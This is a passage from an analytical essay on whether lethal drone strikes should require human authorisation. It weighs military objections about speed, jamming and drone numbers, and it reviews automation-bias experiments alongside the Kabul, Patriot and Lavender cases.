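A supplier's limit binds only the military's use of that supplier's product, and the company can waive it whenever it wants a contract. It also has little bearing on most armed drones, because the software that steers a small drone into a truck is usually a compact image-recognition program that a manufacturer can build without Anthropic or OpenAI. Their terms matter more at headquarters, where large models can summarise intelligence and suggest targets, but neither company's published limits require an officer to check each suggestion before a drone acts on it.

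## Military objections about speed, jamming and numbers

Soldiers, defence ministries and drone makers object that a person cannot always approve a strike in time. The enemy may jam the radio link, or there may be more drones than officers to approve their attacks. An army that waited for approval might also lose to one that didn't. These problems are real, but the figures cited usually justify a narrower exception to the authorisation requirement than the objectors want.

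### Speed

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make AI-guided drones in Ukraine, said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that machines can decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. A faster decision only helps, though, if the slower one would have come too late. Pete Hegseth complained in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His complaint is less relevant because he seems to have meant mainly the process of developing and buying weapons, which an approval rule would barely affect.

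The time available to decide depends on how far away defenders detect a threat and how fast it is moving. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, detected 3 kilometres away, arrives in 60 seconds. A missile flying at 700 metres per second, detected 14 kilometres away, arrives in 20 seconds. If the defenders must fire at least 12 seconds before the threat arrives in order to hit it, they have 48 seconds to decide about the drone and eight to decide about the missile. If four such missiles arrive together, the defenders have two seconds for each.

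The objection about speed is right for missile defence, because nobody can consider a target properly in two seconds. Most campaigners accept this. An automatic gun that fires at an object with nobody aboard is unlikely to kill anyone by mistake if its operators keep crewed aircraft out of the area.

Defence against drones leaves more time. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). If radar detects one 20 kilometres away at the higher speed, the defenders have two minutes. Ukraine has used an interceptor drone in combat that automates 95 per cent of the process, from launch to destruction. But Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said an operator still selects the target with one click. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* adds that the operator picks from a live display of moving threats and gives the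 command to strike. The interceptor's designers had good reason to save time, yet they left the choice of target to a person. This shows that an approval step can fit into a fast interception, although one click doesn't prove that the operator thought about the decision.

Air combat is harder to judge, because there is little public evidence from real battles between armed drones and crewed fighters. Two jets closing at a combined 600 metres per second would meet in 100 seconds from 60 kilometres apart, but in five seconds from 3 kilometres. An officer could identify the enemy aircraft and approve the attack at the longer distance, then leave the manoeuvring to software. If several unexpected aircraft joined the fight, the officer might have to choose again every few seconds over a delayed link, and the side waiting for approval could lose. But the target aircraft would have people in them,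 and one might be an airliner or an ally, so a general exemption for air combat would be much riskier than one for missile defence.

For most strikes on the ground, 30 seconds make no difference. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a pilot of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, said he usually receives a document of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute. The target may be more than 1,250 kilometres away. An army that spends days preparing such an attack and hours flying the drone to its target has time for an officer to spend half a minute approving the strike.

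Vehicles that move after firing leave less time for a human to authorise a strike. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army, describes an attack near Avdiivka in June 2023. Just after a Ukrainian rocket launcher fired, a Russian missile missed it and a Lancet loitering munition chased it. The crew abandoned the truck, and the Lancet narrowly missed. Ukrainian gunners have since learned to fire and drive off.

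If such a truck leaves three minutes after firing and a drone needs two minutes to reach it, the attacker has one minute to spare. A chain of command that ends with a general and a lawyer would probably take too long, but an officer watching the drone's video could easily approve the strike in time, especially since the drone can set off before the decision. Molloy also describes a Ukrainian unit that found a column of Russian armour with commercial drones and organised an artillery barrage within minutes, which suggests that human staff can act quickly enough against targets of this kind. The need for speed therefore supports letting junior officers approve urgent strikes much more than it supports removing human approval.

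People who cite machine reaction times also tend to confuse choosing a target with steering towards it. CSIS reports that the signal between a pilot and a small attack drone can lag by two to three seconds. A car travelling at 90 km/h moves 50 to 75 metres in that time, so a pilot can easily miss it. The lag is a good reason to let software steer the drone into the car, but the pilot can still choose the car as the target.

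The objection about speed is weakest against the rule some campaigners propose, which covers only planned strikes. A strike that staff prepared the day before becomes urgent only if something has changed since, in which case someone should review it.

### How jamming cuts the link

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies that a drone uses. The drone can follow its pilot's commands only if its receiver can pick them out of the noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance in open air. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer on the target is 250 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer. With equally powerful transmitters, the noise would reach the drone 1,600 times more strongly than the pilot's commands. Better antennas and changes of frequency reduce the jammer's advantage, but it grows as the drone approaches the target, which is when the pilot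 most needs control.

CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, a hill or a building can block the signal when a drone dives towards the ground.

Both armies first tried to protect the radio link between pilot and drone. According to Molloy, small attack drones in 2023 mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. They have since spread across a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and many hop between frequencies, so an enemy needs far more jammers to block them all. But the enemy also adapts, and a pilot cannot know beforehand which frequencies will work.

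Terminal guidance lets the pilot hand control to software before the drone reaches the jammer. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike from 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without guidance.

The technique spread quickly in Ukraine. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025. In spring 2026, winged drones with similar guidance began attacking Russian supply convoys up to around 150 miles behind the front. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026).

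### How much terminal guidance helps

The usual claim is that guidance raises a small drone's hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. In 2024 a Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher initial hit rate and predicted a similar result, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) reports both the developers' claim and a unit commander's mixed results. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports a perfect score in early tests of the TFL-1, a module made by one of Azhnyuk's companies.

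The largest official test took place in September 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies each sent a drone 2 kilometres to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had three attempts and needed two hits.

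| Who supplied the figures | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| CSIS's military and company interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Developers, as reported in 2025 | Jamming reportedly stops at least half before they arrive | 80% |
| Early tests of the TFL-1 | No comparison | 10 out of 10 |
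| Ukrainian defence ministry, September 2026 | No comparison | Six of seven companies hit at least twice in three attempts |

Nearly all these figures come from people who make, buy or use the drones, and none comes from an independent trial that flew both kinds against the same jamming. The perfect score does not rule out a lower hit rate, because a module that hit 75 per cent of the time would still score ten out of ten in about one series of tests in 18. A module that hit only half the time would have had an even chance of passing the ministry's test, and the ministry's account does not mention any jamming. The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but Ukraine has also been buying many more of these drones, so the increase does not show how often they hit.

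The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance. A rate of 75 per cent would be roughly double theirs, but about five times the average pilot's.

Even if the reported gains are greatly exaggerated, the benefit of terminal guidance is large. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two. Drones that miss can also kill people. A jammed drone crashes with its explosives still aboard, and although Breaking Defense (2025) assumes that it lands in the countryside, it could land in a town if the target is near one. A ban on terminal guidance would put Ukraine at a serious disadvantage, and Ukraine would almost certainly ignore it.

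### Twenty seconds without a pilot

A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from the target will take another 20 seconds to reach it, and nobody can call off the attack during that time. Someone walking towards the target could cover 30 metres in those 20 seconds, and a car in town could cover nearly 280.

The length of this period varies. Breaking Defense puts the final approach at 100 to 1,000 metres, which would take four to 40 seconds at the same speed. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres. Flying that distance would take two minutes, in which time a bus could arrive from more than 1.5 kilometres away.

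Defenders of terminal guidance reply that the operator has already chosen the target. A rule that required approval before the attack, but no way to stop it afterwards, would permit terminal guidance used this way. The reply fits Lipa's attack on the warehouse and the way these drones usually work. The Euromaidan Press article *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which the link fails several times, and then the screen shows that the drone is awaiting target confirmation. About six seconds later, the drone has locked on and begun its attack.

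But the operator may not have chosen the exact object that the drone hits. Mex said that his software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he places the marker from 2 or 3 kilometres away, it adjusts to the car. This is convenient when there is only one car, but if two are close together, the software may select which one to attack.

The operator may not be able to see the target. An interviewee in Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda article on the Ukrainian forces' use of AI, praised software that spots a target from a kilometre away, when "you" may not even see it. A pilot who confirms a square around a few grey pixels has approved an attack, but he is relying mostly on the software's identification of the target.

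The September test raises the same problem. The Ukrainian defence ministry says a human still decides whether to strike, yet its scenario required the drone to detect the vehicle as well as hit it, and LB.ua says the drone had to acquire the target independently. Both accounts could be accurate if the pilot decided to attack and the software found the vehicle. This makes no difference on a test range with one vehicle, but on a road with an army truck and a delivery van, the pilot would have approved an attack without choosing which vehicle to hit.

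### Keeping the link alive

An army can sometimes keep a pilot in control despite jamming, instead of handing the attack to software. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, and jammers can't affect it. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer away if a child appears. Molloy traces the first documented Russian use of these drones to March 2024, and Ukraine had copied them within a week. By January 2026 they typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports gave ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, with Russia trying to reach 65.

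Molloy's interviewees describe the cable's drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive. The cable catches on trees, so in the woods of Kursk pilots had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many of the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded fibre covered the ground that it wrapped around vehicles' wheels and stopped them.

Radio links can also be made harder to jam. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) lists satellite connections such as Starlink, directional links, and networks in which drones pass signals to one another. Some drones use Ukrainian mobile phone networks. CSIS describes a feature that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it flies through jamming. If the link returns on the other side, the pilot can then look for a target, so the drone crosses the jammed area without software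 selecting one.

These alternatives weaken the claim that jamming makes human approval impossible, but none of them works everywhere. A drone on a 50-kilometre cable cannot reach a convoy 200 kilometres away, and an army may not want to pay for a satellite link on a drone that flies once. For many strikes, an army must realistically choose between using terminal guidance after a person has picked the target and accepting a much lower chance of hitting it.

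### Numbers

Jamming affects one drone at a time, or perhaps a few, but a large attack can overwhelm the people who must approve it even if every link works. Suppose 60 drones must strike within five minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds. That is 30 minutes of work, so the army needs six people working without a pause. If each approval takes five minutes of thought, the army needs 60 people, one for every drone.

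An army could use fewer approvers by starting earlier. One person could approve all 60 targets in the half hour before the attack, but the first approval would be about 30 minutes old when the drones struck. With three people, the oldest approval would be about ten minutes old. One approver would probably be enough for a set of bunkers, but for trucks the army would need the larger team, or a few people to check each target again at the end.

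Military researchers Hepworth and colleagues argue in *Meaningful human command* that human control will increasingly limit what armed forces can do as the number of robots per person rises and the robots become more capable. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators at the front increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. The manufacturers it cites expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but expect a person to keep making the decision to strike.

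Ukraine's experience suggests that approval is rarely what slows an army down. According to Molloy, Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 6,700 a day. If every drone had carried out an attack and each approval had taken 30 seconds, approvals would have taken about 56 hours of work a day, which seven people working eight-hour shifts could do. At five minutes per approval, it would take about 70 people. The real number would be higher, because attacks come in bursts and the approvers have to understand the local situation, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of people who fly, repair and carry the drones.

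Flying a drone takes much more labour than approving its launch. Saving labour matters to Ukraine, whose officers told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat because Russia has far more people. Software that flies the drones frees their pilots for other work, which could include checking targets. CSIS's interviewees also said that guided drones often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, so an officer who approves each launch would have fewer to approve.

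### How many drones one person can supervise

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on reconnaissance drones, explains that the number of drones one person can supervise is limited by how long each can manage alone compared with how long it needs when it asks for help. If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it takes up 30 seconds of every four and a half minutes. One person could look after at most nine of them, with no time to spare. Doubling the time the drones can fly alone would raise the limit to 17.

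DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which planned for teams of up to 250 flying and ground robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, summarises the best-known result, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. The result gives some support to both advocates and sceptics of swarms.

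In at least one of the OFFSET teams, the "one person" also had a lot of help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how that team organised itself over five large field experiments. A commander set the objectives and changed the plan, a swarm operator worked with the commander, and a health engineer had a separate role. A field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and maintained the robots. Some of these people were there only because the experiments used short-lived batteries and had strict safety rules. Even so, an army that counted one operator per 100 robots would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

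Another DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. Some of its trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. The aircraft could evidently continue a mission the commander had set, but nobody could have sent them a new approval while communications were down.

A newer experiment, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), tested a much simpler task. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated how hard they had found the task. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones changed by two between clips. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Several participants said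 sudden increases made them feel stressed or panicked.

This is relevant to an approver who has been watching four drones and suddenly receives requests for permission to strike from twelve. But the participants were not soldiers, and spotting a missing dot isn't much like deciding whether a man is a fighter. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring. They also conclude from earlier research that the limit varies with the task, the display and the behaviour of the drones.

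None of these experiments measured how many lethal strikes a person can approve well. Someone might supervise 100 robots by giving them a general instruction and watching for breakdowns, but approving 100 attacks would require examining 100 places where somebody might die. The limit for approvals is therefore probably much lower, and an army that set it at 100 because of OFFSET would be using a figure for a different task.

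It is also uncertain how soon armies will face the problem at full scale. KSE Institute wrote in late 2025 that Ukraine already fielded drones with swarm intelligence. CSIS had earlier found only small experiments, and no true swarms in which drones communicate and make decisions together. The two may have used different definitions, or the technology may have improved between reports.

If an army has too few approvers for its drones, it can group targets that an officer can judge together, send fewer drones, or spread the attack over a longer period. A slower attack is easier to defend against. If 60 drones arrive over five minutes, the defenders must deal with 12 a minute, but over half an hour they face only two a minute. Campaigners who welcome a limit on the pace of killing should admit that it sometimes helps the defenders of a legitimate target. But if an army cannot find six people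 to approve an attack by 60 armed drones, that is because it chose to spend its money on drones instead of staff.

### Rivals who reject the rule

Azhnyuk's strongest argument, which he made to NPR, is that "we've lost" if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence. After a defeat, he added, Ukrainians would have no chance to argue about the ethics of AI. He has a financial interest because he sells these drones, but he also lives in a country that Russia is trying to conquer.

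The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Ukraine does better by dropping human approval whether Russia keeps it or drops it. Russia can reason the same way, so both drop it, even if both would have preferred a war in which neither did.

This assumes that dropping human approval gives a large advantage. But the impressive hit rates in Ukraine come from drones that attack a target after a person has confirmed it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. No good public evidence shows that an army gains much more by letting software choose the target as well. It could even end up worse off, because a drone that misidentifies a target can attack its own side, as one expert UNN interviewed warned.

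The advantage may grow. Azhnyuk thinks drones could one day choose their own targets, and Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If software became clearly better than people at finding enemy vehicles in heavy jamming, the dilemma would be much harder to escape, because campaigners would be asking a country fighting for its survival to accept a higher risk of defeat.

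A treaty is the usual solution, because each side gives up the advantage only if the other does too. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, reports that Ukraine and China were among the states that expressed support, or readiness to support, a new protocol in November 2026. It also reports that, according to the United States, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Ukraine's government apparently does not think that a binding rule would let Russia win. But it may expect a rule loose enough to allow its present drones, and China has previously wanted one that would let it keep making the weapons.

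Reciprocity works badly when compliance is hard to verify, because a government could persuade itself that the enemy had already broken the rule. Letting a state suspend the rule if an independent body confirmed a serious breach might help. Many countries joined the 1925 ban on chemical and biological weapons on similar terms, reserving the right to respond in kind if an enemy used such weapons first.

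Reciprocity should have limits. The law of war does not allow an army to stop protecting civilians because the enemy has stopped. A Russian breach is therefore a poor reason to suspend human approval if approval mainly protects Russian civilians, though suspension is easier to defend if approval mainly restrains attacks on tanks and radars.

Supporters of the rule also worry about accidental war. Suppose two hostile countries have armed drones patrolling along their border, and each drone is allowed to return fire within two seconds. One drone mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile and fires. The other side responds, and the drones could exchange fire several times within 20 seconds, before a duty officer has time to intervene. Requiring human approval would slow the exchange enough for somebody to ask whether the first shot was a mistake.

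In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off, saying that the likely deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. A system that retaliated automatically would not have given him the chance to cancel. The loss was also easier to tolerate because no pilot had died, so drones may make some crises less dangerous, provided that people decide how to respond.

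The danger of accidental war is a serious reason for rivals to agree on human approval of strikes before fighting starts. Security experts in both China and the United States have called for limits on military AI, including in nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times. The danger is a less persuasive reason for Ukraine and Russia, which have been at war for years. One mistaken drone strike between them is unlikely to start a new war, though a strike on a NATO country might.

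### Which exceptions the rule could survive

The objections justify some exceptions, and campaigners could accept several without giving up much. The table compares these with looser versions, under which the rule would forbid little.

| Reason for an exception | Version that campaigners could accept | Version that would empty the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weapons leave only seconds | Supervised systems may fire automatically at missiles and drones with nobody aboard | Drones may attack anything that a commander considers a threat |
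| The enemy jams the link | A drone may finish its attack on an object that the operator has identified, within a set distance | A drone may look for its own target whenever the link fails |
| A target is about to escape | A junior officer who can see it may approve the strike | Nobody needs to approve urgent strikes |
| There are too many targets | One approval may cover targets that an officer can judge together | An officer may approve a whole area because checking it would take too long |
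| The enemy breaks the rule | An independent finding allows a temporary suspension for attacks on military equipment | A government may suspend the rule whenever it suspects a breach |

An exception to mandatory human authorisation is easier to abuse if the attacker can create the conditions for it. An army cannot make an enemy missile appear, so an exception for missile defence is fairly safe. But it can lose contact with a drone by switching off the radio or never installing one, and it can make approval impossible by launching 500 drones with two officers on duty. If the law excused attacks whenever approval was impractical, armies could avoid the rule by planning attacks that way.

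An exception for jamming would need especially careful limits because jamming is common. If jamming stops at least half of small attack drones, a clause that let drones choose targets after losing contact would apply to about half of their attacks. The distance limit keeps this exception small. Campaigners would have good reason to refuse a 3-kilometre limit near a town, though they might accept it over an empty stretch of front.

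Drafters should be most suspicious of a general exception for military necessity, because commanders can describe nearly any strike as urgent, and some will sincerely believe it. A narrower clause could let a named officer approve a strike immediately on less information than usual, but require the officer to explain afterwards why it was urgent. This would cover almost every emergency in which a person still has time to approve the strike.

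## Whether human approval prevents wrongful strikes

The case for mandatory authorisation depends on officers spotting mistakes fairly often. An officer who has half a minute to approve an urgent strike may spot a mistake, or may approve the strike without checking. In experiments, trained people resist bad advice from machines better than the general public does. But in Kabul in 2021, an American drone crew killed a family after watching one car for about eight hours, with commanders and analysts looking on.

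### What an approver needs

Human approval works as a check only if the approver can learn something that might change the decision, which requires evidence from outside the system being checked. Suppose software flags a house because a militant's phone is inside, and the officer's screen shows the house with a red box around it. The officer cannot tell from this image who has the phone. Only a separate source, such as recent video or an informant, could reveal that the militant sold it last month.

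The approver also needs time to look at that evidence while the attack can still be stopped, and needs to know what kinds of mistake the software makes. An approver who knows that it tends to mistake farm machinery for rocket launchers can check for that error, whereas knowing that it is right 90 per cent of the time is little help with a particular target.

Human approval can prevent wrongful strikes only if the approver is free to refuse. An officer who has to prove that a target is innocent to refuse a strike, or whose superiors compare the number of approvals on each shift, will learn to approve strikes.

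Frequent refusals do not necessarily prevent many wrongful strikes. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. An officer who refuses one in ten at random will remove about 10 wrong targets and 90 right ones. A more careful officer who refuses 80 of the wrong targets and none of the right ones will refuse fewer in total but prevent about eight times as many mistakes. An army's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of careful checking unless the army also shows that the refusals were correct.

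### Volunteers who trusted a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether a robot could persuade people to carry out a simulated drone strike. They reminded volunteers that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight greyscale pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had had. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the volunteer could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile.

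The robot had warned the volunteers that it could make mistakes, but in fact its opinions were random.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

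After the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers were less accurate than chance. The robot's human appearance explains little of this, because people still changed their answers 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box.

The volunteers who gave way had some reason to, since it is reasonable to listen to a seemingly competent partner when you can't remember what you saw. The marked picture had gone, so they had nothing to check, and nobody told them after each round whether they had been right. They had also been less confident than those who stood firm, averaging 49 out of 100 in the laboratory, compared with 66.

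A drone crew is in a much better position than the volunteers because it can often replay the video. But an officer who sees only a name and a computer's score is in much the same position as they were.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received randomly correct or incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others were told that testing was still under way.

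Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure alone does not measure automation bias, because some of the changes corrected mistakes and the rounds counted include those in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, hardly better than guessing.

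The estimated chance that people would change an answer on an AI's advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a one-day course could make approvers trust the software more.

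### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also cared more about how well the adviser had been tested than about whether it was a human or a machine.

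Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, much more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their analysis includes 516 rounds, nearly as many as would be expected to have any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of advice gives about 524). Many of the "rejections" may have come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

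The largest experiment with military personnel provides evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, but giving them more detail closed the gap.

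This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes because, as in the example of the 1,000 targets, officers who are reluctant to approve strikes do not necessarily judge them correctly. If extra detail helps an officer see that a recommendation is sound, more approvals are an improvement, but if it merely makes a bad recommendation look thorough, more approvals mean more wrongful deaths. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

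For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee officers in Australia films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees either used a mouse to shoot or held their fire. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, some of them wrong. The labels had no significant effect in a first round with 54 trainees or in a second round with 27 others and blurrier films.

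This is reassuring when a label is wrong, but it also means that a correct label may not prevent a mistaken strike. In the clear films, the researchers estimate that a trainee would make the correct decision 94 per cent of the time when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he held an oddly shaped camera. About two trainees in three would therefore have shot the man with the camera, and a correct label would not have measurably helped him. The researchers also report that trainees were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire. That is hard to reconcile with the 32 per cent figure, and it probably means that 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire were correct.

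Advice can change what people think is right, as well as what they think they see. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then gave them a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 30 of the 62 moved towards it. The robot was as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

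### What the experiments can say about drone crews

Laboratory experiments show that uncertain people rely on advice, and rely on it more when they cannot check it. These experiments do not establish how often a Reaper crew or a Ukrainian quadcopter pilot would follow bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

Real crews have advantages that the volunteers lacked, including training, colleagues, lawyers and video they can replay. They also know the people on the screen are real. But crew members get tired and frightened, some have lost friends, and their superiors want results. Soldiers in an experiment may also be more careful than usual because they know researchers are watching.

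The most important difference may be repetition. A volunteer in Holbrook's experiment made 12 decisions, while an approver in a war may make thousands, most of them on good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If software is right 99 per cent of the time and an officer approves 40 targets a day, it will make a mistake about once every two and a half days, by which time the officer will be used to agreeing. Better software could reduce the number of wrong targets but make each remaining one harder to catch.

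### Kabul and the Patriot batteries

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone followed a white Toyota around the city. The crew and analysts believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had been loading probably held water. A missile from the drone killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

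Humans made every decision in the strike. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed it and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. People who expected to see a bomber took each stop and package as evidence of a bomb. Said found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought someone not looking for a child could easily miss the child. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

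A law requiring human authorisation would not have saved the Ahmadi family, because the strike would have complied with it. The people involved had hours of video and could have refused, but nobody was looking at independent evidence or had the job of arguing that the driver might be innocent.

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq fit the usual description of automation bias better. In March an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. In their account, the failures began with an error in an automated decision aid, and a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made them worse.

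In the first accident, the software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the aircraft's friendly identification signal did not get through. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not taught them enough about false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

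A human supervised the Patriot but had no good way to check it and believed that waiting could be fatal. The Army had taught the crew to act as they did, so this was not simply a failure of individual character.

People can also wrongly overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that in 1988 the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A rule that humans always make the final decision would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado.

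### Brief checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants. Its sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

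The Israeli military disputed this, saying Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

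These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a commander could make every final decision while relying on an identification that an analyst had checked for 20 seconds. The dispute is over how much the analysts did, and nobody outside the military has the records to settle it.

If the reported check was typical, it did almost nothing to prevent wrongful strikes. Confirming that a target is male would catch the error if a woman were carrying a militant's phone. But one would expect such a system to mistake male police officers or aid workers for militants when their call patterns are similar, and the check would miss those errors.

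Israel's army was large enough that it could have checked each name for longer, even with 37,000 on the list. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 26 people working eight-hour days could finish in a month.

In the version that Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders knew the error rate and decided to accept it. If so, the analysts were carrying out a policy rather than suffering from automation bias, and teaching them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless the policy changed.

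### Nearly 1,000 targets in a day

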